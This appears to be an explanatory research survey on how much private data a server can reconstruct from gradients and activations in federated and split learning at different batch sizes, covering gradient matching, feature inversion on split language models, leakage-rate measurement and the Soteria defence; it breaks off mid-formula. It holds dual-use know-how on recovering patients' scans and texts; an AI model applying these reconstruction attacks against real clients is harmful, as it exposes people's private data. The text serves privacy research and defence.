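# Measuring and reducing leakage from shared representations at different batch sizes

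## What is shared, and why batch size should matter

Neural networks normally learn from data gathered in one place. In collaborative training, the owners of the data (the clients) keep it on their own machines, compute something from it and send only the result to a server, which coordinates the work. The result looks nothing like the original data, such as a photograph or a sentence, but whoever holds it can sometimes reconstruct the original or a close likeness, which is called leakage.

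How much an attacker can recover depends partly on the batch size, B, which is the number of examples that a client processes together. Sound mathematics supports the common assumption that a large enough batch protects everyone in it, but only for some of the messages that clients send.

A network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes another list, called its activations. The activations that one input produces at a layer are that input's representation there, also called an embedding or feature. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a score for how wrong the output is. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.

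### Who sends what

In federated learning, clients send gradients or model updates. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gives the phone keyboard as a typical use. A phone receives the current next-word model, computes an update from what its owner has typed, and sends back only the update. The server combines updates from many phones and starts the next round.

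In the simplest variant, the update is one gradient, averaged over the phone's examples. In federated averaging, the variant that McMahan and colleagues introduced, the phone takes many training steps and then sends the changed model. A phone with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of 10 takes 300 steps, so its message carries traces of all 600 examples even though B is 10. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on federated learning, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often test only the one-step variant, where each message covers one batch.

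Split learning cuts the network in two. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a radiology centre that runs its scans through the first few layers and sends the activations at the cut to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and sends back the gradient at the cut, which the centre uses to update its own layers. The server never receives the scans, but in this basic form it does receive the labels, which here are the diagnoses. A U-shaped variant keeps the last layers at the centre, so the diagnoses stay there too.

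These activations can be larger than the input. In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) count 4,096 numbers at the cut of a ResNet-18, a common image network, for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. The picture itself, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, is only 3,072 numbers, so the size of the activations does not force any loss of information.

Split inference uses the same kind of cut after training. *DRAG* (2025) credits the idea to Kang and colleagues in 2017 and describes its aims as speed and lower power use on small devices. For example, when a patient types a medical question, the phone runs the first blocks of a language model and sends the server one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word). The server runs the rest of the model and returns the answer, and neither side sends gradients. Fan and Wang (2026) study this case in *What Does the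 Server See?*

The usual attacker in all these arrangements is a passive server, which follows the protocol and only studies what it receives. An active server also tampers with the model to extract more information.

Clients send either activations, with one vector per example, or gradients, with one array per batch. An attacker can also approximate the class average (the mean representation of examples with the same label) from a gradient, although clients don't deliberately send it.

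### The gradient of a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer every output depends on every input. The layer multiplies its input, the representation r, by a table of weights W and adds a list of biases b, which gives a = Wr + b. Let d be the error signal: how much the loss changes with each entry of a. If the weight in row j and column k moves by a small amount, output j moves by r_k times that amount, and the loss by d_j r_k times that amount. So the weight gradient for one example is the table of all products d_j r_k, which is the outer product d rᵀ, and the bias gradient is just d. For a batch, the client averages:

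G = (1/B) Σ dᵢ rᵢᵀ  and  g = (1/B) Σ dᵢ

For a layer with three inputs and two outputs, let r = (2, 1, 3) and d = (0.5, −1). With B = 1, the rows of G are (1, 0.5, 1.5) and (−2, −1, −3). Both are multiples of r, so the server can recover r up to scale from G alone. To recover r exactly, it also uses the bias gradient g, dividing the first row of G by the first entry of g, 0.5, to get (2, 1, 3).

Adding a second example with r₂ = (0, 4, 1) and d₂ = (1.5, 3) changes the rows of G to (0.5, 3.25, 1.5) and (−1, 5.5, 0), and g to (1, 1). Dividing the rows by the entries of g now leaves them unchanged, and each row is a mixture of the two representations. The first is 0.25 r₁ + 0.75 r₂, and the second is −0.5 r₁ + 1.5 r₂. The attacker also can't identify the batch from G and g alone, because two representations equal to the rows of G, with error signals (2, 0) and (0, 2), produce exactly the same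 values.

The server still learns something about the representations, because the weights in each row add up to 1 after the division. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this fact to build an attack. In the example, it means that both representations lie on the line through the two rows. This layer's gradient isn't enough to determine where on the line they lie, but outside knowledge can help. If the layer's inputs are never negative, as happens after the common ReLU function, the server can rule out the impostor batch because it contains a −1.

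Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved the single-example result for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, if the error signal has at least one non-zero entry. If only fully connected layers come before it, the server can repeat the step back to the original input. If convolutional layers come first, as in most image networks, the server obtains a representation that it still has to invert.

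The class average can be recovered from the gradient of a classifier's last layer, which has one row of weights per class. With the standard loss, an example's error signal for a class is the probability the network gave that class, minus 1 if the example belongs to it. When the network gives wrong classes little probability, the gradient for the "cat" row comes almost entirely from the cats in the batch. Dividing that row by the matching entry of g gives roughly a weighted average of the cats' representations, or roughly a single cat's representation if the batch contains only one. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses this division to extract individual representations from a mini-batch. For this attack, the number of examples per class matters more than B.

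### Gradient matching

Division works only on fully connected layers. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced a general attack that searches for the input instead. The attack starts with random noise in the shape of an input, plus a random label, and runs both through the shared model to obtain a dummy gradient. It measures the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the real one over all layers, calculates how that distance changes with each dummy pixel, and adjusts the pixels and the label to reduce it. It repeats these steps until the two gradients match, by which time the noise should have become the private image. For text, the attack searches over token embeddings, then picks the nearest real token for each.

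The first demonstrations used conditions that made the attack easier. The networks had random, untrained weights, and Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function because their optimiser needed second derivatives. Geiping and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients, ignoring their lengths, and added a penalty on noisy-looking images. Which attack is stronger depends on the target network. On a trained ResNet, the newer method raised average reconstruction quality from 6.9 to 13.95 decibels (higher means a closer copy). On the small untrained network from the original experiments, the older method remained far better, at 46 decibels against 18.

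### Why a larger batch looked safer

Intuitively, a larger batch should leak less because its gradient is averaged over more examples. McMahan and colleagues suggested in a footnote that the sum of many gradients from a dense network is harder to attack, though they allowed that attacks were still possible. The same footnote gives a counterexample in which the model's inputs are word counts, so the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user has typed. Averaging over more messages hides which message a word came from, but the gradient still reveals that the user typed it.

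Geiping and colleagues tested the intuition on a batch of 100 CIFAR-100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the objects in the best five were still easy to make out. They had expected the distortion to be spread evenly across the batch. Because it is not, a mean quality score can look reassuring while a few people lose their privacy altogether, so it makes sense to count the share of examples recovered.

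Each extra example also adds unknowns, while the gradient stays the same length. Zhu and colleagues attributed their attack's slowdown on larger batches to the growing number of variables, and the attack worked only up to a batch size of 8. *Theoretical Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) proves a theorem based on this count. Suppose the model has N parameters and the batch has B examples of p numbers each. The Jacobian J is the N-by-Bp matrix showing how each entry of the update responds to each number in the batch. If the rank of J is below Bp, some change to the batch leaves the update as it was, so the server cannot single out the true batch. This is always the case when N < Bp, because J has only N rows.

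McMahan and colleagues trained two networks on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The smaller network has 199,210 parameters, so the condition holds when B is at least 255. The larger, a convolutional network, has 1,663,370 parameters, so B must be at least 2,122.

The condition guarantees less than it seems to. Its proof replaces the update with a first-order approximation, so it holds only approximately, and only for small changes to the batch. Even if the server cannot determine the batch uniquely, it may still recognise it, because the alternative might be the same photographs with faint noise, or might differ in only some examples. Geiping and colleagues liken the case of too few equations to recovering an image from incomplete data, where knowledge of what images look like fills much of the gap. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee recovery either, because the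 equations are still non-linear and may be too ill-conditioned to solve.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They derive an upper bound on the attacker's error in gradient matching that grows with the square root of B, and they recommend larger batches as a defence. But the bound assumes a search landscape with a single valley, while Bouros and Liavas describe the real one as highly non-convex. An upper bound that grows with B also doesn't show that the error itself grows.

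The remaining argument concerns the rank of G, the number of independent directions among its rows. Each example contributes one outer product, which adds at most one to the rank. While B is smaller than both dimensions of the layer, a passive server can normally infer B from the rank. It also knows the B-dimensional space in which all the representations lie. *SPEAR* (2024) explains that the server still lacks a B-by-B matrix that undoes the mixing. For eight CIFAR-10 pictures entering a fully connected layer, this reduces the unknowns from 24,576 pixel values to 64 matrix entries.

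Once B reaches the layer's width, the representations can span the entire space, and this knowledge no longer helps an attacker. *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (2020) derives a similar threshold by counting hidden units, with a full batch recoverable when the units outnumber B. In the smaller digit network, the first hidden layer has 200 units, so the protection based on rank starts at about 200 examples, close to the threshold of 255 from the parameter count. In the convolutional network, the fully connected layer has 512 units, and the two thresholds are 512 and 2,122. Between these two batch sizes, attacks that rely on low rank no longer apply, though the parameter count still leaves room for a unique solution.

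For language models, the total number of tokens in the batch is the number to compare with the layer's width. *Backward Lens* (2024) shows that each token adds its own outer product to the weight gradient, and *DAGER* (2024) states the resulting limit for attention layers. In a layer 768 wide, twelve messages of 64 tokens reach this limit.

Researchers long assumed that the unknown mixing matrix gave enough protection when the batch size was below the width. *SPEAR* reports that, until 2024, they considered exact recovery infeasible for any batch larger than one. Several attacks now target the matrix directly, some using blind source separation, a statistical method for unmixing signals.

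### Activations sent directly

None of these arguments applies to activations that leave the device unmodified. When a client in split learning processes 64 images together, it sends 64 separate vectors, and the server can attack each one independently. The gradients that come back across the cut are also separate for each image, so raising B makes the message longer without protecting any of the images.

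Batch normalisation in training mode is the exception. It subtracts the current batch's mean from each activation and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so an image's representation depends slightly on the other images in the batch. This dependence gives little protection, because the layer shifts and rescales whole channels without blending images together. The other images' influence also shrinks as B grows, since the batch's mean and standard deviation settle towards fixed values. At inference the layer uses stored statistics, and the influence disappears.

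The matching attack is feature inversion, which searches for an input whose representation fits the observed one. Fan and Wang run it on split language models. They pass random embeddings through the client's part of the model and adjust them over 2,000 steps to make the output match the intercepted activations. They then replace each embedding with the nearest token. On patients' questions to doctors, averaging 112 tokens, precision (the share of recovered tokens that belong to the original) ranged from 96.8 to 99.99 per cent across ten models. The attack assumes that the server knows the client's layers, which is natural when the server's owner supplied the model but less so in split learning, where clients may keep their layers private.

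Theory explains why text can be recovered so well from activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts give a transformer language model different activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one text therefore fits a given set of activations, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

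Geiping and colleagues showed that, for a single image, inverting the gradient is strictly easier than inverting the last convolutional representation, at least in networks that end in a fully connected layer, because that representation can be recovered from the gradient, which also contains other information. A larger batch removes this advantage because the gradient then contains only mixtures of the images' contributions, while each image's activations are still shared separately.

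### Three meanings of "robust"

Defences against leakage are often said to provide robustness, but the word has more than one meaning. In most of machine learning, a robust model withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks on split learning, use the word for resistance to privacy threats, which includes making inputs hard to rebuild from activations. "Inversion-resistant" is a clearer term for a model whose inputs are hard to rebuild, since a model can have either this property or robustness to adversarial examples without the other.

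Robustness is "certified" when a proof limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks not yet devised. The proof may concern wrong answers or privacy. For privacy, it usually relies on differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise. Showing that particular attacks fail does not establish such a limit. Cihangiroglu and colleagues, who shrink activations with a random projection before sending them, point out that formal guarantees for such projections require added noise and a single release, whereas split learning sends activations repeatedly. They therefore make no formal claim and test their defence against attacks.

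## Defining and estimating a leakage rate at each batch size

The leakage rate, R(B), is the expected share of examples in a batch of size B that an attacker recovers closely enough to count. To measure it, an experimenter needs a similarity score s and a threshold t. Let x₁ to x_B be the private examples and x̂₁ to x̂_B the reconstructions, each paired with an original. Then

R(B) = E[ (1/B) Σ 1{s(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ) ≥ t} ]

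where 1{…} is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The expectation E averages over everything random, such as which examples enter the batch and where the attack's search starts. For a distance, where lower means more alike, the inequality points the other way.

### Rate, count and the chance of any leak

The expected number of leaked examples is B × R(B), which can rise as the batch grows even if the leakage rate R(B) falls. An attacker who recovers 100% of a batch of 8 gets 8 examples, and one who recovers 70% of a batch of 256 gets about 179. Each person's risk is lower in the larger batch, even though each message exposes more people.

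Whether the rate or the count matters more depends on how many messages the attacker sees. Suppose a hospital processes 2,048 scans once each. With batches of 8, it sends 256 messages, and an attacker who reads them all recovers all 2,048 scans. With batches of 256, it sends 8 messages, and the same attacker recovers about 1,434. But an attacker who reads only one message recovers more scans with the larger batch, about 179 instead of 8.

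*MineGrad* (2026) attacks LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. On questions from Yahoo, it recovered 99.7% of tokens at a batch size of 8, 89.4% at 16, 64.9% at 32 and 45.9% at 64. The rate fell by more than half, but if the texts are of similar length, the number of tokens recovered per message rose almost fourfold. These are shares of tokens, so they don't show how many whole texts leaked.

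R(B) alone doesn't determine the chance that at least one example in a batch leaks, so the experimenter has to count the batches with at least one leak. If examples leak independently, the chance is 1 − (1 − R(B))^B. A rate of 5% in a batch of 8 gives a 34% chance of at least one leak, and a rate of 1% in a batch of 256 gives 92%. But if each batch leaks either completely or not at all, the chance is R(B), which is 1% for the larger batch.

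### Scores for representations and inputs

The usual score for a recovered representation is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. After a ReLU no entry is negative, so cosine similarity can't fall below 0, and unrelated vectors often score well above it. Correlation corrects for this by first subtracting each vector's mean. In the two-example batch used earlier to illustrate mixing, one true representation was (2, 1, 3) and the server's first mixture was (0.5, 3.25, 1.5). Their correlation is −0.63, although their cosine similarity of 0.65 could be mistaken for partial success.

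Bouros and Liavas use cosine similarity to evaluate their attack on VGG-16, a convolutional image network, because earlier work had already shown how to turn recovered representations into images. This measures how well the attack separates the batch, but not how recognisable the final images would be.

For images, mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels, and PSNR expresses the same error in decibels. Both penalise an otherwise perfect copy that is shifted by a few pixels. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure within small patches. LPIPS runs both images through a pretrained network and compares the activations. Its scores track human judgement of similarity more closely.

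LPIPS doesn't track human judgement of privacy very closely, though. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, attacked 14 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and asked five people per reconstruction what it showed. They ranked the classifiers by how often people recognised the reconstructions, then compared this ranking with each score's ranking. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, SSIM reached 0.29, LPIPS 0.40, and a separate classifier that tried to name the reconstructed objects 0.70. The experiment compared models, not batch sizes, so it doesn't prove that LPIPS gives the wrong curve for R(B), but it is a good reason to use more than one score.

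Identification is a stricter test in which the reconstruction must be enough to pick out the original from a pool of candidates. It needs no similarity threshold, but the size of the pool affects how hard the test is to pass, as a threshold would, since finding one photograph among 50,000 is harder than among 50.

### How the threshold changes the curve

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, call the threshold a policy question, because it should mark the least leakage that would seriously harm the person concerned. In their example, a reconstructed photograph of a car has a legible number plate but the wrong background. A score for the whole image could miss that leak. Conversely, Du and colleagues show reconstructed clocks with the right outline but the wrong time.

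Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. But LPIPS depends on which pretrained network computes it. Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, scored the same CIFAR-10 reconstructions with two networks. The average was 0.288 with VGG and 0.087 with AlexNet, so by this cut-off the attack fails with VGG and succeeds with AlexNet. The choice of network also changed whether the new attack scored better than its closest rival.

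The threshold can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose the LPIPS scores are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 at a batch size of 8, and from 0.05 to 0.45 at 64. With a threshold of 0.1, the leakage rate falls from 50% to 12.5%. With a threshold of 0.25 it falls from 100% to 50%, and with 0.45 it stays at 100%. Reporting only one of these thresholds could make the larger batch seem to greatly reduce leakage or not reduce it at all, so it is better to publish the full distribution of scores, or at least the leakage rate at several thresholds.

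### Matching reconstructions to originals

A gradient is an average over the batch, so it contains no information about the order of the examples. Comparing reconstructions with originals position by position would therefore count two perfect reconstructions in swapped positions as failures. *FEDLAD* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, instead uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total LPIPS distance. It uses LPIPS because PSNR is a poor measure of similarity when objects have moved within the picture. One-to-one pairing also stops a single blurry reconstruction from counting as a match for several originals.

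Matching makes chance successes more common in larger batches, because each original is compared with more reconstructions. If an unrelated guess has a 1% chance of passing the threshold for any given original, about 8% of the originals in a batch of 8 have at least one unrelated guess that passes, compared with about 92% in a batch of 256. One-to-one pairing lowers the false rate somewhat, but the rate still rises steeply with B if the experimenter pairs to get as many passes as possible.

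### Subtracting what a guesser would score

A leakage estimate should subtract the score of a guesser who never saw the message from the attacker's score. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) defines this baseline as the success probability of one fixed guess based only on prior knowledge of the data. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) similarly uses the best reconstruction available without the output under attack.

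*Data Reconstruction* (2024) counts a reconstruction only if it would rarely succeed against a fresh dataset from the same source. The paper avoids holding every attacker to the same fixed baseline because recovering the Mona Lisa achieves little if most datasets of that kind contain it, while recovering an unusual picture is a real breach.

This suggests a practical baseline for R(B), which is the score R₀(B) that each set of reconstructions gets against a fresh batch of the same size with the same labels, after the same matching. The labels should be the same because the server can often infer them, and knowing that a picture shows a cat already makes the picture easier to guess. If R is 40% and R₀ is 25%, the message accounts for 15 percentage points of leakage.

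The baseline matters most for attacks that use image generators. Baglin and colleagues (2026) note that GGL, an older attack of this type, produces convincing pictures of the right class that are not faithful to the private originals.

### What must stay fixed as B varies

A client that makes E passes over N examples with batch size B takes U = EN/B steps before sending its update. With 512 examples and one pass, a batch size of 8 gives 64 steps and a batch size of 256 gives 2. Extra steps make the attack harder. On four CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.019 after one step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. So if the client's data stay the same, a larger batch hinders the attacker by adding averaging but helps the attacker by removing steps. Experiments on the defence Soteria have this confound.

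Changing B also changes at least one of N, E and U. The cleanest design uses a single step on a single batch, so N = B. This isolates the effect of averaging, although real clients that take many steps may leak less.

Repeated labels also need to be controlled for, because some attacks assume that labels don't repeat, which is partly why they perform worse as B grows. With ten equally common classes, fewer than 2% of random batches of 8 have eight different labels, and every batch of 16 has repeats. One solution is to use a dataset with many classes and draw every batch without repeated labels.

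The training stage also affects the result, and not always in the same direction. Du and colleagues found that attacks on VGG-11 stopped working after about 15 rounds of training. In the *FEDLAD* benchmark, the GradInversion attack (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, *See through Gradients*, 2021) improved as training went on. Models trained with different batch sizes reach different stages after the same number of steps, so the experimenter should save one set of weights and use it for the attacks at every B.

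The attacked layer should have the same width at every batch size B, since several of the theoretical limits depend on how B compares with that width. The attacker should also have the same knowledge at every B. Bouros and Liavas test their attack with wrong estimates of the batch size, because such an error changes both the subspace the attack searches and the number of inputs it tries to rebuild.

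With a fixed computing budget, an attack can spend less computation on each example in a larger batch. Yin and colleagues gave GradInversion 20,000 iterations per batch, while the *FEDLAD* benchmark gave every attack 50. If measured leakage falls as batch size grows, the drop may partly reflect attacks that stopped too early. Running each attack until it stops improving, or plotting the curve at two budgets, would show whether this is happening.

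The batch-size comparison by Baglin and colleagues shows how hard these factors are to separate. They tested four attacks on LeNet, a small image network, with CIFAR-10 batches of up to 32 images. They attacked every 500 steps over 10,000 steps of training and repeated each experiment five times. SSIM generally fell as the batch grew, but GradInversion did best at a batch size of 8, with an average SSIM of 0.645, before dropping to the level of older attacks at larger sizes. They explain this by saying that training with batches of 8 reached small gradients sooner, and that repeated labels hurt the attack at 16 and 32. If they are right, the peak comes from training stage and labels, not from averaging.

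### Why the batch is the unit of resampling

The examples in a batch share one gradient and one run of the attack, so they tend to leak or stay safe together. Treating them as independent makes the estimate of R(B) look more precise than it is.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (B − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two examples in the same batch. For example, 20 batches of 256 contain 5,120 examples. If ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so the data give about as much precision as 5,120 / 13.75 = 372 independent examples. At R = 0.7, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 372), or nearly 5 percentage points, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 1.3.

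Increasing the batch size barely raises the effective number of examples. If ρ stays the same, doubling the batch size to 512 raises this number from 372 to 386, whereas doubling the number of batches raises it to 745. With ρ = 0.05, a batch of any size is equivalent to at most 20 independent examples.

The experimenter can calculate the leakage rate for each batch and work out the margin from the spread of those rates, without estimating ρ. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random, should likewise redraw whole batches. Published samples are often small when counted in batches. Bouros and Liavas, for example, average over only five.

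### GradInversion at batch sizes up to 48

Before 2021, attacks on ImageNet photographs worked poorly on batches larger than one. GradInversion recovers the labels from the last layer's gradient, then runs gradient matching from several starting points at once and pulls the results towards a consensus picture. Yin and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 with 224-by-224-pixel pictures at batch sizes up to 48, the limit of their 32-gigabyte graphics card.

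They also introduced Image Identifiability Precision (IIP), the share of reconstructions whose most similar image in the original dataset is the true original. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between representations from late in the network. IIP fell gradually as the batch grew, but was still about 28% at a batch size of 48, or roughly 13 identified images per message. If the search covered the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images per class, guessing from the label alone would be right 2% of the time.

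The leakage estimate for batch size 48 comes from 240 images, or only five batches. If the within-batch correlation were 0.05, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, but five batches are too few to estimate that correlation well.

Some images were much more exposed than others. When Yin and colleagues built batches using only the image with the largest gradient from each class, IIP nearly doubled at a batch size of 48. An average over random images therefore understates the risk to people with unusual data.

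The experiment also favoured the attacker in two ways. First, the server received the batch normalisation statistics of the private batch. Du and colleagues consider this a strong assumption because clients don't normally have to send them. In tests at a batch size of 8, replacing these statistics with the network's stored averages worsened LPIPS from 0.484 to 0.633. Second, the label recovery assumes that no label repeats within a batch. Yin and colleagues consider this reasonable with 1,000 classes, but if the classes are equally common, about two-thirds of random batches of 48 contain a repeat.

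### Radiology reports at batch sizes of 64 to 256

Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues measured leakage from much larger batches (*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, July 2026). They simulated six hospitals training a small transformer on medical text cut into 32-token sequences. They compared three tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) on three collections of text and ran each combination five times.

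Their server is active and inserts a layer of 1,000 units, called bins, with staggered thresholds. Subtracting one bin's gradient from its neighbour's leaves only the contribution of tokens that fall between the two thresholds. If there is only one, the server recovers its embedding exactly, by the same division as for a batch of one. If several different tokens share a bin, the server recovers only a blend of their embeddings. A batch of 64 sequences contains 2,048 tokens, and a batch of 256 contains 8,192, so tokens share bins more often as B grows.

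Across all combinations, the server rebuilt between 30.6% and 43.5% of sentences exactly. The table shows the results for discharge summaries with the GPT-2 tokenizer, along with a second run of the whole experiment from the paper's appendix. The counts are approximate because they are the rate for sentences multiplied by the number of sequences in the batch.

| Batch size | Main experiment | Sequences leaked | Second run | Sequences leaked |
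|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 42.1% | 27 | 64.7% | 41 |
| 128 | 40.7% | 52 | 46.4% | 59 |
| 256 | 37.3% | 95 | 27.3% | 70 |

In both experiments, the rate falls and the count rises as the batch size grows, but by very different amounts. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the rate by about a tenth in the main experiment and by more than half in the second run. Both used the same attack, and the authors don't explain the difference. They base their conclusions on the main experiment and warn against treating the second run as a replication of its exact-sentence figures. The results seem to establish the direction of the effect but not its size.

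Leakage also varied widely between training rounds, which the averages did not show. Some rounds at a batch size of 256 leaked about as much as rounds at 64, measured by how many short word sequences the reconstructions shared with the originals.

Two features of the data make these rates harder to interpret. A report typically supplies between 5 and 40 sequences, and several can land in the same batch, so a batch can contain fewer patients than sequences. Discharge letters also contain many stock phrases, such as "It was a pleasure taking care of you", and the rates aren't adjusted for what a guesser familiar with such letters would get right. In a separate check for medical content, the server recovered 12.5% of a list of 1,440 clinical terms from 100 reconstructed summaries with the GPT-2 tokenizer, and 18.1% with a tokenizer designed for radiology.

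### A measurement procedure

1. Decide what counts as one example (a sequence, a report or a patient), and choose the scores and thresholds before running any attack.
2. Save one set of model weights and use it at every batch size. Take one step per message, and keep the label mix, the attacked layer and the attacker's knowledge the same.
3. Draw at least 20 separate batches at each B, and more if the margin of error is too wide.
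4. Attack the undefended model at every B as a positive control. In the *FEDLAD* benchmark, strong noise cut GradInversion's SSIM from 0.645 to 0.015 at a batch size of 8, which shows that the noise worked. At 32, where the attack already does poorly without a defence, a low score would show very little. If the attacker uses a trained decoder, check first that it works on new undefended examples.
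5. Attack the defended model with the same budget, then again with an attack adapted to the defence.
6. Match reconstructions to originals one to one, and repeat the matching and scoring against fresh batches to obtain R₀(B).
7. For each B, report R(B), R₀(B), the expected count B × R(B), the share of batches with at least one leak, and the worst batch. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole batches.

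## Class-average representations at batch sizes 8 to 32 and the Soteria defence

Leakage doesn't always fall as the batch grows. In *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to recover the average representation of each class on a client's device, and their estimates were mostly closer to the true averages with larger batches. They also designed a defence that zeroes part of one layer's gradient. Its name comes from the conference version of the paper, *Soteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021). Later attackers bypassed the defence, in the simplest case by ignoring that layer.

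### Why each class gets its own rows

The gradient of a fully connected layer is the average over examples of the outer product d rᵀ, where d is an example's error signal and r is its representation. This average can be split into a sum of contributions from each class. Examples of the same class tend to have similar d and r, so Sun and colleagues approximate the average of d rᵀ within a class by the outer product of the average d and the average r. The error is the covariance between d and r within the class, which is small when the examples are alike. Under this approximation, every row of a class's contribution is a multiple of the class-average representation.

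The server still has to find rows in which one class dominates. The last layer is the easiest place to start, because it has one row per class. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. A cat then has an error signal of −0.9 in the cat row and 0.1 in every other row. If a batch of 32 contains 16 cats and 16 dogs, the rows of the gradient are:

- cat row: −0.45 r̄(cat) + 0.05 r̄(dog)
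- dog row: 0.05 r̄(cat) − 0.45 r̄(dog)
- each of the other eight: 0.05 r̄(cat) + 0.05 r̄(dog)

The cat row is mostly the cats' average with its sign reversed. If the cat and dog averages are similar, their rows are about four times as long as the others, so the server can also tell which classes the client holds.

The method works much worse if the batch contains all ten classes in equal numbers. The cat row is then −0.09 r̄(cat) plus 0.01 times each of the nine other averages. Those nine weights add up to 0.09, so anything the classes have in common cancels, and the remainder may not look much like the cats' average.

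Earlier layers have no row labelled "cat", so the server works backwards from the last layer. The network that Sun and colleagues used ends in three fully connected layers, with 120, 84 and 10 outputs. The cat row of the last layer gives the server 84 numbers, one for each output of the previous layer. The server picks the largest ones and adds up the matching rows of the previous layer's gradient. Units that respond strongly to cats should have gradients that come mainly from cats, so the sum approximates the cats' average representation one layer earlier, up to scale. The server then repeats this step to reach the first fully connected layer.

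### Correlations on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues simulated 100 devices, each holding 20 CIFAR-10 images from each of two classes. In each of 200 rounds, ten randomly chosen devices trained the network and sent back their updates. The table shows the correlation between the inferred and true class averages at the input to each fully connected layer, averaged over devices and rounds. The number of steps is calculated by dividing the 40 images per device by the batch size and rounding up.

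| Batch size | Passes over the data | Steps per message | First layer | Second layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 5 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 10 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 32, all classes on each device | 1 | – | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

With one pass over the data, the correlations generally rose with batch size and were highest at 32. The exceptions were the last layer, where the correlation was the same at 16 and 32, and the first layer, where it was slightly higher at 8 than at 16. The paper seems to state in one sentence that the correlation decreases with batch size, but this contradicts its table and its argument that training on more batches mixes the classes together.

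The correlations probably rise because each device always has 40 images, so a larger batch means fewer steps and the model changes less. Averaging doesn't hinder the attacker here as it normally would, because the attacker wants an average. The rows with more passes support this explanation. Five passes at a batch size of 32 gave almost the same correlations as one pass at 8, and ten passes gave lower ones.

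These correlations are not leakage rates in the sense of R(B). Each message reveals at most two class averages, however many images the device holds, and the average of 20 cats reveals little about any one cat. Leaking a class average would matter more in face recognition, where a class may be a single person. Sun and colleagues also give no baseline. The cats on another device might have a very similar average representation, in which case a correlation of 0.99 would reveal little beyond the fact that the device holds images of cats.

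### Unequal class distributions

The last row of the table shows how much the attack depends on each device holding only a few classes. This is common in practice. A specialist clinic, for example, sees some diseases far more often than others.

In *SVDefense*, Luo, Yau and Song (2025) tested whether uneven classes also make whole images easier to reconstruct. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied a balance ratio ρ. They kept all the images of one digit, a share ρ of the next, ρ² of the one after, and so on, so ρ = 1 means equal classes. For each ρ, they ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on 128 batches of ten images. The reconstruction error rose steadily as the classes became more balanced.

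Luo and colleagues suggest that a gradient dominated by one class is less diverse and so easier to invert. Part of the effect could also come from the scoring, because when nearly every image in a batch is a 7, a generic 7 is close to each of them in pixel terms. Subtracting the fresh-batch baseline R₀(B) would separate the two explanations.

### How Soteria chooses what to zero

Soteria alters the gradient of a single fully connected layer, called the defended layer. Sun and colleagues based this choice on an experiment with a network of one convolutional and one fully connected layer. Gradient matching failed when it used only the convolutional gradients, but using only the inferred representations produced images that looked as good as those from the whole gradient. They concluded that leaked representations are the essential cause of privacy leakage in federated learning.

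Let r be the true representation entering the defended layer and r′ an altered copy. X is the private input, and X′ is the input that an attacker would reconstruct from r′. The client looks for the r′ that solves

maximise ‖X − X′‖₂ subject to ‖r − r′‖₀ ≤ ε

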